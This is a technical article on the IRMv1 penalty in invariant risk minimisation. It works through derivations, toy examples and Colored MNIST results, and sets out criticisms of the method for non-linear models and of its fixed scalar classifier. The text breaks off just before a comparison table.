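# Criticisms of the IRMv1 penalty: failure in non-linear models and sensitivity to its weight

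## What the IRMv1 penalty is and how it was derived

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training predictive models to ignore correlations that change from one source of data to another. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed both an ideal optimisation problem and a practical substitute, IRMv1, which adds a penalty to an ordinary training loss. IRMv1 is the form people run, and papers from late 2026 still use it as a baseline. It also draws most of the criticism. Critics hold that the penalty stops working once the model is non-linear, and that results depend too heavily on the penalty's weight. Both complaints stem from particular steps in the derivation.

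### Environments and shortcuts

The usual illustration is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most of camels show desert. A neural network can therefore reach a low training error by labelling green pictures "cow" and beige pictures "camel", but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The background is a shortcut feature, whose relation to the label depends on where the pictures came from, while the animal's shape is an invariant feature, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere.

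Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all the training data pooled together. Both features lower that average, so nothing in ERM favours one over the other. Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping the data separated by environment, meaning a data source with the same prediction task but somewhat different correlations. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from the other. Each country is an environment. The change from 80% to 90% is evidence that grass is unreliable, and shuffling the two sets together destroys that evidence. The makers of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, shuffled their data in this way when they mixed the writers so that training and test data would look alike.

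The aim is a predictor f with a low loss in the worst environment, including environments nobody has sampled:

R_OOD(f) = max over all environments e of Rₑ(f),

where Rₑ(f) is the expected loss in environment e and OOD stands for "out of distribution". Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, still state the goal in these terms.

Arjovsky's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, points out a problem with the cow example. Shape predicts "cow" perfectly and grass only 90% of the time, so with unlimited data ERM would rely on shape and need no correction. A better test needs a shortcut that predicts the label better than the intended feature does during training, as in the next two examples.

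### Three variables

The smaller example has two inputs, X1 and X2, and a target Y:

- X1 is Gaussian noise with variance s.
- Y is X1 plus fresh noise with variance s.
- X2 is Y plus fresh noise with variance 1.

X1 causes Y, which causes X2. One training environment has s = 10 and the other has s = 20. Unseen environments may change the equations for X1 and X2 in any way, for instance by setting X2 to a million.

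Of the three possible least-squares regressions, only the one on X1 alone gives the same result in both environments, a coefficient of 1. Regression on X2 alone gives s/(s + ½), which is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. Regression on both inputs gives 1/(s+1) for X1 and s/(s+1) for X2, which also change with s.

ERM does not find that rule. On the pooled data, with equal amounts from each environment, the best coefficients are 1/16 for X1 and 15/16 for X2. These give a mean squared error of about 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second, compared with 10 and 20 when predicting from X1 alone. Using X2 therefore cuts the training error by a factor of ten or more. But if X2 is set to a million, the ERM prediction is wrong by more than 900,000.

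Arjovsky and colleagues find that three existing alternatives don't help here. Minimising the loss of the worst training environment is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses, and every such weighting in this example gives X2 a coefficient between 0.91 and 0.95. Domain adaptation learns features with the same distribution in every environment, but the distribution of X1, the feature worth keeping, changes with s. Invariant causal prediction, an earlier method from statistics, selects variables whose regression errors have the same distribution in every environment, but the noise in Y also changes between environments.

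### Full IRM

The proposal splits the model in two. A feature map Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. (The name "classifier" stays even when the task is regression.) Full IRM is the problem

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w.

The constraint requires the same classifier to be optimal in every environment. For squared loss and cross-entropy, the best unrestricted classifier is the conditional expectation of Y given the features. The constraint therefore means that wherever environments share a feature value, the average label at that value must be the same in all of them, which is true of shape but not of grass.

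IRM is difficult to solve because each constraint contains its own optimisation problem. Checking whether a candidate Φ is admissible requires training a classifier to its optimum in every environment, and any change to Φ moves all those optima. Such nested problems are called bilevel, and they are hard in general. In *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) prove that a bilevel problem built from smooth functions can have a discontinuous objective, and that bilevel problems with polynomial functions are one level above NP, the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. These are worst-case results for bilevel problems as a whole, and they don't show that any particular IRM problem is intractable. Bilevel problems are easier when the inner problem is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest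 point.

Practitioners mostly avoid the difficulty. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* lists the options as of 2026: reformulations, approximations and heuristics without a guarantee of the global optimum. These include gradient methods. IRMv1 avoids two steps that, according to *On Penalty Methods for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization and First-Order Stochastic Approximation* (2023), the standard gradient method requires: solving the inner problem and estimating the inverse of its matrix of second derivatives.

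### From the constraint to the penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues first replace the hard constraint with a penalty. They minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e)], where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e and λ weights this penalty against the risk Rₑ. When λ = 0, this is ERM. They then have to choose D.

They start with linear classifiers and squared loss, where the optimum has a formula: wₑ = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY], with both expectations taken in environment e. The obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and wₑ. It behaves badly, and the three-variable example shows why. Let the features be X1 and c·X2, so that c controls how much of the shortcut gets through, and let w = (1, 0), which ignores the second feature. For any c other than zero the optimal classifier undoes the scaling by putting s/((s+1)c) on the second feature, and the squared distance works out as

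(s/(s+1))² · (1 + 1/c²).

As c shrinks towards the correct value of zero, the penalty grows without limit, then drops to zero at exactly c = 0. An optimiser following the slope would therefore increase c to reduce the penalty, moving away from the answer. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the penalty as approaching zero for large c. In their example it levels off just below 1, but this doesn't affect the argument. The matrix E[ΦΦᵀ] stops being invertible at c = 0, so the inner problem loses its strong convexity exactly where Φ stops using the shortcut.

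The remedy is to avoid the inverse. The optimal classifier satisfies the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], and one can penalise the amount by which w violates them:

D_lin = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖².

In the example this is s²c², a parabola with its minimum at c = 0. In general, D_lin is a polynomial in Φ and w that is zero exactly when w is optimal. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it is not always convex.

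The penalty D_lin can still be reduced without changing the predictor. Multiplying the features by a small number γ and dividing the classifier by γ leaves every prediction and the loss unchanged, but multiplies D_lin by γ². Features a thousand times smaller, for example, make the penalty a million times smaller. This is possible because many pairs of Φ and w describe the same predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix w in advance and train only Φ. They argue that this loses no generality in principle, because an invertible transformation of the features can turn any non-zero w into any other. They also state that as λ grows, the solutions tend to those of full IRM with a linear classifier.

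If any fixed vector will do, then so will (1, 0, …, 0), which reads only the first feature. That looks suspicious, and they answer the suspicion with a theorem about linear models. Write the whole predictor as a vector v of coefficients. Then v splits into some linear feature map and a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

vᵀ∇Rₑ(v) = 0 for every e.

The condition is necessary because, if w is optimal on top of Φ, the loss has no slope along any predictor that Φ allows, including v. It is sufficient because, if every environment's gradient is orthogonal to v, one can choose a Φ that discards all those gradient directions and keeps v. The left-hand side of the condition is the slope of the loss as one scales v up or down, so for linear models a single number, the overall scale of the prediction, is enough to test for invariance, and the classifier can be fixed at 1.

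The last step extends this to other losses and to non-linear feature maps. Up to a constant factor, D_lin with w = 1 is the squared derivative of the loss with respect to w, and that derivative exists for any differentiable loss. The result is IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ] over Φ.

Φ is now the entire predictor, and w is a dummy that never changes. In a yes-or-no classification task with cross-entropy loss, the derivative in each environment is the average of f·(p − y), where f is the network's raw output, p is the probability it implies and y is the label, 0 or 1. The derivative is zero when the predictor is neither over- nor underconfident overall, meaning that multiplying all its outputs by the same number would not lower that environment's loss. Requiring the derivative to be exactly zero in every environment gives a constrained problem called scalar IRM,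 which IRMv1 approaches as λ grows. The theorem about scale covers only linear feature maps. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same formula for non-linear ones without a corresponding theorem.

Networks train on small random batches, so the gradient in the penalty is a noisy estimate. Squaring it gives a value that is too large on average, by the variance of the noise. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore multiply estimates from two independent batches from the same environment, which gives the right value on average, although a single product can be negative. Their sample code splits one batch into even- and odd-numbered examples to get the two estimates. It also multiplies the loss, but not the penalty, by 0.00001, which is equivalent to a λ of 100,000. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which includes IRMv1 among its baselines for finding concept directions in language models, uses the same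 even-odd split.

### The penalty at work on the example

With three variables one can solve everything by hand. Take the predictor aX1 + bX2. Its derivative with respect to w, at w = 1, is zero when

s[(a+b)(a+b−1) + b(b−1)] + b² = 0.

For a single value of s, this equation describes an ellipse, so with one environment, every predictor on the ellipse has zero penalty. The ellipse includes that environment's own ERM solution, because rescaling an optimal predictor cannot improve it.

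The equation must hold for both s = 10 and s = 20. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the square bracket must be zero, which leaves b² = 0. With b = 0, the bracket reduces to a(a−1), so a is 0 or 1. The two possible predictors are therefore X1, which is correct, and the constant zero. The loss term selects X1, because its summed error over the two environments is 30, compared with 60 for the constant zero. In this example, the method finds the intended predictor from two environments, with no information about which input is the cause.

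However, the penalty is small at the pooled ERM solution. The derivative there is +0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second, because the predictor is slightly too large for the first and slightly too small for the second. The squares add up to 0.69. Moving from the ERM solution to X1 raises the summed loss from 1.9 to 30, so λ has to exceed about 41 before the right predictor has a lower penalized loss than the ERM one. At any finite λ, the minimum is still slightly away from X1, because the penalty is flat at X1 while the loss still falls as b rises.

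Arjovsky and colleagues also ran a larger version of this linear experiment, with ten-dimensional inputs, hidden common causes and scrambled variables, in eight variants. They chose λ on one of the three training environments. IRMv1 recovered the causal coefficients more accurately than ERM in every variant, and in most by orders of magnitude.

### Colored MNIST

"Invariant Risk Minimization" uses Colored MNIST as its non-linear test, as does most of the later dispute. Each digit gets a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. Flipping that label in 25% of cases gives the final label. The digit's colour, red or green, matches the final label except in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

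The label noise takes care of the wrinkle in the cow example. Shape can predict the final label at most 75% of the time, and colour predicts it 85% of the time across the two training environments. More data will not rescue ERM, because colour really is the better predictor until the test, where it is right only 10% of the time. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on this task and averaged ten runs:

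| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

The ERM network relies mostly on colour and does far worse than chance at test time. Compared with ERM, IRMv1 is about 17 points less accurate in training and about 50 points more accurate at test. The greyscale network receives no colour information, so its test accuracy shows roughly what removing the shortcut completely would achieve, and IRMv1 comes within about six points of it. IRMv1's test accuracy varies more between runs than ERM's, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points against 0.6. Arjovsky and colleagues found that the IRMv1 network was not fully invariant, particularly for its most confident predictions, and suspected that it had too few examples there.

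These results are from 2019 and used small networks, but the contrast between ERM and IRMv1 has held up. In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) fitted predictors to frozen features from CLIP, a pretrained image network, and got 17.02% for ERM and 59.89% for IRMv1. They caution that such figures are not directly comparable with the original ones. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) reports figures between 69.8% and 72.3% for later variants of IRM.

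### What the authors left open

Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the penalty to linear classifiers leaves a gap. A feature map that sends every input to zero makes all linear classifiers equally good, so its penalty is zero, yet the resulting predictor is not invariant unless the labels happen to average zero. They reply that the loss term would rule out this predictor. They also expect that a low loss will generally push Φ towards features on which the fixed classifier beats non-linear ones as well, but they offer no proof. They ask whether both the loss and the penalty might fail to rule out some non-invariant predictors, and how to build a penalty for non-linear classifiers.

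In the thesis, Arjovsky explains why the existing formula does not extend to non-linear classifiers. A zero gradient proves that a classifier is optimal only if the loss is convex in that classifier, which is true for linear classifiers with the usual losses. For non-linear classifiers, a zero gradient may indicate only a saddle point, and Arjovsky calls enforcing invariance against them "a completely open research problem".

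The other gap is that the original guarantee covers only linear models. For these, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across enough sufficiently varied training environments implies invariance across all environments, with the number required growing with the size of the model. They hoped for a non-linear version, in which each environment's constraint would again remove some freedom until only the invariant predictor was left, but they could not find a way to state the required variety condition and prove that it usually holds. The thesis partly closes this gap with a theorem that needs roughly as many environments as the model has parameters per feature. A network with a million parameters and one output would need about a million environments, and the theorem still assumes the variety condition.

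Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024) later gave a proof for neural networks, but for a different method, in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*. They show that two environments can be enough. In their setting, the feature map can only keep or drop each variable in a given list, which suits a table of measurements better than the pixels of an image.

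More encouragingly, the thesis also proves that for a family of problems that includes Colored MNIST, two environments suffice for almost any two colour-flip rates, however flexible the feature map. But the proof assumes full IRM's definition of invariance, which requires the average label at each feature value to match across environments. The theorem does not cover IRMv1, which scored 66.9%, because IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling the output would help.

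## The view that the objective itself fails for non-linear models

Arjovsky and colleagues left a guarantee for non-linear models to future work. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) argue in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that the hope for one was misplaced, because a flexible model can look invariant on practically all the training data and rely on shortcut features everywhere else. They attribute this problem to the IRM objective itself, not to the approximations that lead from it to IRMv1, so even a perfect solution of the optimisation problem would not guarantee the right predictor.

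### The data model

Each example starts with a label y, which is +1 or −1. Two groups of hidden features depend on it:

- k invariant features, which are Gaussian with mean y·μ₀ and variance σ₀², the same in every environment;
- m shortcut features, which are Gaussian with mean y·μₑ and variance σₑ², where μₑ and σₑ belong to environment e.

The learner observes both groups only through an input x = f(invariant features, shortcut features), where f can scramble the features in any way that loses no information. In a photograph, the invariant features might describe the animal and the shortcut features the background. The learner has E training environments and unlimited data from each, so a failure cannot come from small samples.

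The goal is to recover the predictor that ignores the shortcut features and applies logistic regression to the invariant ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues call it the optimal invariant predictor. For a single Gaussian feature of this kind, the best coefficient is twice the mean divided by the variance, and the same formula gives 2μ₀/σ₀² for the invariant group in every environment. Adding the shortcut features would lower the training error, but a new environment may have any μₑ, including one that points the other way.

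### Linear models: a matter of counting environments

Suppose first that f is linear and the feature map must be too. Rosenfeld and colleagues study the constrained problem in which one vector of classifier coefficients must be optimal in every training environment. They prove that the optimal invariant predictor solves this problem only if the number of training environments, E, is greater than the number of shortcut features, m. If E is at most m and the training means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses shortcut features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower training error than the optimal invariant predictor.

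For example, take two shortcut features with variance 1, whose means are 3 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 3 in the second. Neither feature satisfies the constraint alone, because its best coefficient is 6 in one environment and 2 in the other. But their sum has mean 4 and variance 2 in both environments, so its best coefficient is 4 in both and it satisfies the constraint. If a third environment flips the sign of both means, the sum predicts the wrong label there.

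The general method is to look for a direction along which the mean of the shortcut features is the same multiple of σₑ² in every training environment. This gives one equation per environment in m unknowns, so a solution exists if E ≤ m.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when the mixed feature is strong enough, a predictor that uses only shortcut features satisfies the constraint and makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor. In their simulations with variance 1, this remained possible until the number of environments reached roughly m − k, or about 90 with 100 shortcut features and 10 invariant ones.

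They also tested the linear case experimentally, with three invariant and six shortcut features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the shortcut features 99.8% in distribution. Over five runs, IRM did about as badly as ERM on reversed correlations with six or fewer environments, apart from an occasional success at six. With seven or more, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. However, training often collapsed to the ERM solution, and they had to search for a λ and a learning rate that worked across all five runs.

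The threshold is one too low in some cases. For example, suppose the only features are an invariant one with mean 1 and variance 1, and a shortcut with mean 2 and variance 1 in the first environment and mean 5 and variance 3 in the second. There are more environments than shortcut features, so the theorem should apply. But the sum of the two features has mean 3 and variance 2 in the first environment, and mean 6 and variance 4 in the second, so its best coefficient is 3 in both. Predicting from the sum gives error rates of 1.7% and 0.1%, against 15.9% for the invariant feature alone. If these numbers change slightly, a mixture in different proportions still has the same best coefficient in both environments. The proof excludes such cases by a condition on the variances that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe as almost always true, but the condition never holds with exactly m + 1 environments.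 One more environment removes the problem, again barring coincidences, so the safe count is m + 2. This changes little in the argument, since the requirement is hard to meet because of m, not the extra environment.

### The 2019 count

Arjovsky and colleagues had a count of their own, for linear regression. Let d be the number of observed inputs and r the rank of the feature map, meaning the number of independent features it keeps. Their theorem, under which invariance in training carries over to every environment, asks for more than

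d − r + d/r

environments "in linear general position". That phrase is a requirement of variety: for every non-zero vector x, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε], one from each environment, must span more than d − r dimensions (X is the input and ε the noise in the label). Each such environment removes one degree of freedom from the set of invariant solutions. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the variety requirement fails only for a vanishingly small set of cases.

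For the experiment with three invariant and six shortcut features, d is 9 and the ideal r is 3, so the 2019 formula requires more than 9 environments, while Rosenfeld and colleagues require more than 6. The difference is much larger for images. If a linear f spreads the same nine features over 10,000 pixels, the rank is at most 9 and the 2019 formula requires more than 11,000 environments, while Rosenfeld and colleagues still require more than 6. They also object that the 2019 theorem doesn't connect the rank r to the objective that training minimises, and doesn't cover what happens with fewer environments.

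Arjovsky and colleagues thought their count of required environments was pessimistic, since two were often enough in their experiments. The two results are compatible because Colored MNIST has only one shortcut, colour, and a single shortcut needs few environments. Photographs may have thousands. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect m to be far larger than E in practice, and later work such as *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) looks for methods that need fewer environments.

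### Non-linear models: balls around the training means

Rosenfeld and colleagues construct an explicit example of a bad predictor for a non-linear f and an unrestricted feature map. They use the penalised objective with a learned vector of classifier coefficients, where the penalty is the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to the whole vector.

The construction relies on a property of high-dimensional Gaussians, which is that nearly all samples lie at about the same distance from the mean. With 1,000 shortcut features of variance 1, that distance is about √1000, or 31.6. So one can draw a ball slightly larger than this around a training mean and catch almost everything. The steps are:

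1. Choose a number ε slightly above 1. Around every training mean μₑ, and also around −μₑ, draw a ball of radius √ε·σₑ·√m.
2. If an example's shortcut features fall inside any ball, the feature map outputs the invariant features and sets the rest to zero.
3. If they fall outside all the balls, the feature map outputs every feature, shortcuts included.
4. The classifier uses the correct coefficients for the invariant features and the ERM coefficients for the shortcut features.

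The balls come in pairs because examples with label −1 cluster around −μₑ. The pairing also makes examples of both labels equally likely to fall inside the balls, so the invariant coefficients remain the best ones there.

The share of training data outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−m · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8).

With m = 1,000 and ε = 1.5, this fraction is exp(−31.25), or about 3 in 10¹⁴. The construction and the optimal invariant predictor give identical outputs on all other inputs, so someone would need tens of trillions of examples to expect to see one on which they differ.

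The penalty is even smaller. Rosenfeld and colleagues bound it by a constant times p²(c·m + the average of ‖μₑ‖²), where c depends only on ε. If the training means have a squared length of about 1,000, the bound in their proof is roughly 10⁻²³, or 10⁻¹⁸ after multiplying by 100,000, the effective λ in the original sample code. On the rare examples outside the balls, the construction matches the ERM solution, which has a lower loss. This saving in loss shrinks in proportion to the share of such examples, while the penalty shrinks with the square of that share. For a fixed λ and enough shortcut features, the bad predictor therefore often has the better score.

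Now take a test environment whose mean lies at least (√ε + δ)·σₑ·√m from every training mean and from its negative. Almost all of its examples fall outside the balls. When the variances are equal, the construction matches ERM on all but a share

q = 2E / (√π·δ) · exp(−δ²)

of the test data. With ten training environments and δ = 3, q is about 0.0005.

The last part of the theorem concerns reversed correlations. It assumes that the test mean is a negative combination of the training means, −Σαₑμₑ, and that the ERM coefficients for the shortcut features are reasonably good in each training environment. If the reversal is large enough, the error rate on the test environment exceeds 0.975 − q. In the example, the predictor is wrong on more than 97% of the test data, although it could not be distinguished from the correct one with any realistic amount of training data. The condition on the size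 of the reversal is not demanding. By the paper's rough estimate, a quantity near m must exceed one near k + √(k + m), and with 10 invariant and 1,000 shortcut features these are about 1,000 and 42.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM can give assurance only when the training environments roughly cover the space of possible environments. In that case ERM, or training for the worst environment, should do just as well.

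The result is stronger because the theorem concerns a vector of coefficients, while IRMv1 tests only the overall scale of the prediction. The derivative in IRMv1 is the dot product of the coefficient vector and the vector gradient, so its square is at most the vector penalty times the squared length of the coefficient vector. A predictor that passes the stricter vector test with such a small penalty also passes IRMv1's test, so replacing the scalar classifier with a vector would not prevent the failure.

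### How much the theorem proves

The theorem proves that a bad near-optimum exists, but not that training reaches it. To get there, a network would have to unscramble the features, recognise whether an example is typical of some training environment, and switch rules if it is not. Only examples outside the balls would encourage this switch, and in practice there are none, but no examples discourage it either. What a network does outside the balls depends on its architecture and on how training went, which the theorem does not cover. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that the optimal invariant predictor is a stationary point of the constrained problem, meaning that the loss has no slope there, but they warn against treating this as reassurance.

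In an appendix, Rosenfeld and colleagues also use the same predictor to extend the proof to rival penalties, such as one on the variance of the loss between environments. Because the predictor matches the optimal invariant predictor on all but a share p of the data, its error rate can hardly vary between environments, with a variance of at most p²/4. A similar construction works against any objective that scores an unrestricted model only on its training data, because such an objective barely depends on the model's behavior where there are no data. Extending the linear theorem to these penalties requires an extra assumption, such as equal variance in all environments, or a differently mixed feature.

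IRM is hardly unusual in being unable to control a model where it has no data. But it was promoted as a method that would extrapolate where ERM does not, and the theorem shows that the penalty alone cannot make it do so. The feature map must also be restricted in some way. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested this in their 2021 conference talk, which lists limiting the complexity of Φ among the open questions.

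Later positive results do restrict the feature map. The proof by Gu and colleagues only lets it keep or drop listed variables. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) also works with sets of observed variables. Under two conditions on the environments, it proves that the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all direct causes of the label and none of its effects, so the smallest invariant set is the direct causes alone. A feature map that can only select variables cannot behave differently inside and outside a ball. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* noted in 2023 that nobody had yet proved that solving full IRM minimises the loss in the worst environment.

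### Environments that hardly overlap

Another objection to the construction is that it works only because the environments hardly overlap, which lets the feature map memorise where the training environments are. If a test environment produced many examples that also occur in training, the predictor would have to treat them as it did in training. Overlap also matters in Ahuja, Wang and colleagues' comparison of how much data IRM and ERM need.

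The objection is correct about the construction, but how much it matters depends on the dimension. In the earlier example, with 1,000 shortcut features of variance 1 and ε = 1.5, a test example's squared distance from a training mean is about 1,000 plus the squared distance between the two means. The ball's squared radius is 1,500, so most test examples fall outside it once the means are more than √500, or 22.4, apart. The formal condition, with δ = 3, requires 134, which is stricter than necessary and favors IRM, because the proof overestimates how far the test data spread in any one direction. Two environments 22.4 apart have practically no examples in common, but a shift of only 0.7 standard deviations in each of the 1,000 features is enough to separate them that far.

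The theorem guarantees very little when there are few shortcut features. For ten features and ε = 1.5, the upper bound on the deviating share is 73%. Larger values of ε tighten the bound, but they also enlarge the balls and push the required test environment further away. The theorem does not apply to Colored MNIST, which has a single colour bit.

The argument about reversed correlations also has a gap, because this particular predictor can pass the test people usually have in mind, in which the same shortcut appears with its sign flipped. If a test environment exactly reverses a training environment, its mean is −μₑ. The construction has a ball there, so the predictor would use only invariant features and do well. The near-total error requires a reversal that also moves away from every training environment, such as the reverse of several environments mixed together.

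### Do trained networks end up there?

The closest experiment is in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which examines a related loophole. The constraint compares environments only at feature values they share, so a network can avoid the constraint by learning features whose values do not overlap between environments. The extreme case is a feature that identifies the environment.

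To encourage this, they built a variant of Colored MNIST with three colours. In one training environment 90% of examples have label 1, and in the other 10% do. Green marks label 1 in the first environment, blue marks it in the second, and red marks label 0 in both, each with probability ρ. A network that identified the environment perfectly and output its probability of label 1, 0.9 or 0.1, would have an IRMv1 penalty of zero and a cross-entropy loss of 0.33, against 0.56 for a predictor that is right 75% of the time. In the test environment the labels are balanced and red mostly marks label 1.

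Guo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, chose models by their validation loss on the training environments, and averaged the test accuracy over ten runs:

| ρ | ERM | IRMv1 | ERM on greyscale images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 30.2% | 58.0% | 73.1% |
| 0.85 | 27.8% | 50.6% | 73.5% |
| 0.90 | 24.6% | 49.3% | 73.6% |

IRMv1 is much less accurate than the greyscale network, and the gap grows with ρ. In the original Colored MNIST, both training environments have the same share of each label and similar colours, so colour hardly identifies the environment. Guo and colleagues say this is why the original test does not reveal the loophole. When they changed the training data step by step from the original dataset to the new one, IRMv1's accuracy fell gradually.

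This is weaker evidence for the loophole than it appears. With 25% label noise, if the digit has the same relation to the label in every environment, each label's share must fall between 25% and 75%. This dataset's shares of 90% and 10% require that relation to differ between environments, so the digit is not an invariant feature and IRM should not be expected to select it. Guo and colleagues also balanced the labels in each environment, which removes this problem, and found no improvement. But after balancing, red has the same relation to the label in both training environments, so "red or not red" counts as an invariant feature. Even full IRM would choose it, because it predicts the label better than the digit does and fails only at test time. The accuracy figures therefore do not show that the networks used the loophole by learning features that do not overlap. They do count against the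 claim that IRM behaves just like ERM, since IRMv1 scored more than 20 points higher than ERM at each of the three settings.

*Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) gives more direct evidence that a model can have a low penalty and still rely on shortcuts. It reports results for IRMv1 trained with 25,000, 12,000 and 6,250 examples per environment. The penalty was close to zero each time, but the predictions became more like ERM's as the amount of data decreased. The cause here is a shortage of data, which Rosenfeld and colleagues had deliberately excluded by assumption.

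Without assuming high dimensions or distant test environments, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the training losses add up to at most δ, the IRMv1 penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how quickly the loss's slope changes as one rescales the prediction. Any predictor with a low enough training loss therefore has a low penalty, whichever features it uses. The penalty is most likely to miss a shortcut when the training environments are alike and the shortcut works almost perfectly in all of them. If colour matched the label 99.9% of the time, a predictor based on colour could have a loss below 0.01 in every environment, and its penalty would be small too. In the original Colored MNIST, colour alone gives losses of about 0.50 and 0.33, which are too high for the bound to guarantee a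 low penalty unless the network also lowers its loss by memorising individual examples.

None of these experiments directly tests the non-linear theorem, because none moves the test environment steadily further from the training environments while holding everything else fixed.

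## The view that the fault lies in the fixed scalar classifier

Rosenfeld and colleagues hold that even a perfect solution of the IRM problem can rely on shortcuts. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, mostly blame the practical version, especially its replacement of an unrestricted classifier with the fixed number 1. Their main example has two inputs, each +1 or −1, and unlimited data, so the failure doesn't depend on high dimensions or memorised regions. Full IRM solves the example, but scalar IRM, the exact problem that IRMv1 approaches as its weight grows, picks a predictor that relies on the shortcut more than ERM does. This answers a question Arjovsky and colleagues had asked, by showing that a non-invariant predictor can do well on both the loss and the penalty.

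### What each version tests

For squared loss, a predictor f satisfies the constraint of full IRM if, in every environment and for every output value o,

E[Y | f(X) = o] = o.

If the predictor outputs 0.8 for a group of inputs, the labels in that group must average 0.8 in each environment. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the four people who proposed IRM, gives the corresponding condition for cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers: once the features are known, the environment carries no further information about the label.

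Scalar IRM only asks whether multiplying all the outputs by a common factor would lower the loss. For squared loss, the answer is no when

E[f(X)·Y] = E[f(X)²],

which is a single equation per environment. The second condition follows from the first: multiply both sides by o and average over the outputs. In terms of classifiers, if no function of the features beats the current one, then no rescaled copy of it does either. So every fully invariant predictor passes the scalar test.

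The reverse fails because the scalar test measures only an average. A predictor can be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, and still pass if the errors cancel. Surprisingly, they can cancel in every environment at once, even though the environments differ.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, explain why the scalar equations don't force anything to stay constant across environments. Under full IRM, the average label at output o must equal o in every environment, so the environments have to agree. In the scalar condition, the right-hand side is E[f(X)²], which changes with the environment, so each environment can satisfy its own equation without agreeing with the others. Huh and Baidya extend the argument to tests that combine several non-linear changes of the output instead of the single rescaling.

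The question matters beyond IRMv1, since Yoshida and Slavakis list five methods from 2022 and 2023 that build on the same penalty.

### The two-bit example

The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input stands for the digit and equals Y except in 10% of cases. The second stands for the colour and differs from Y with probability β, which depends on the environment. Given the label, the two errors are independent. Training uses β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, and the test environment uses β = 0.9, which reverses the correlation between colour and label. The loss is half the squared error.

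The digit is already the better predictor in training, unlike in the original Colored MNIST, so this is a fairly mild problem.

Since the data look the same if every sign is flipped, consider odd predictors, whose output changes sign when both inputs do. Such a predictor has two free values. Its output is a times the digit when the two bits agree, and b times the digit when they differ. Equivalently, it is a linear rule with coefficient (a+b)/2 on the digit and (a−b)/2 on the colour. There are four cases:

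| Case | Probability | Output × label |
|---|---|---|
| Both bits match the label | 0.9(1−β) | a |
| Neither does | 0.1β | −a |
| Only the digit does | 0.9β | b |
| Only the colour does | 0.1(1−β) | −b |

Adding up the cases gives

E[f²] = (0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b²,

E[f·Y] = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b.

The scalar test requires these to be equal. Collecting the terms with and without β turns that requirement into

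[0.9a² + 0.1b² − 0.9a + 0.1b] + β·(a − b)·[1 − 0.8(a + b)] = 0.

For a given predictor, the left-hand side is a straight line in β. A straight line that is zero at two different points is zero everywhere, so a predictor that passes in two environments passes for every β from 0 to 1. The constant part and the part multiplied by β must therefore each be zero. The part multiplied by β can be zero in two ways.

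If a = b, the predictor ignores colour, and the remaining part becomes a² − 0.8a = 0. So a is either 0, which gives the constant zero predictor, or 0.8, which gives the correct predictor, 0.8 times the digit.

If a + b = 1.25, substituting b = 1.25 − a gives a² − 1.25a + 0.28125 = 0, with roots 0.9557 and 0.2943. This adds two predictors that use colour, one with a = 0.9557 and b = 0.2943 and the other with these values swapped.

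Neither satisfies the full IRM condition, because whenever a and b differ, one can tell from the size of the output whether the bits agree, and the average label at that output depends on β. Only the zero predictor and the correct one satisfy the condition.

### Which solution the loss selects

Scalar IRM chooses the solution with the lowest training loss. The table compares the four candidates with ERM and gives the training loss as an average over the two environments.

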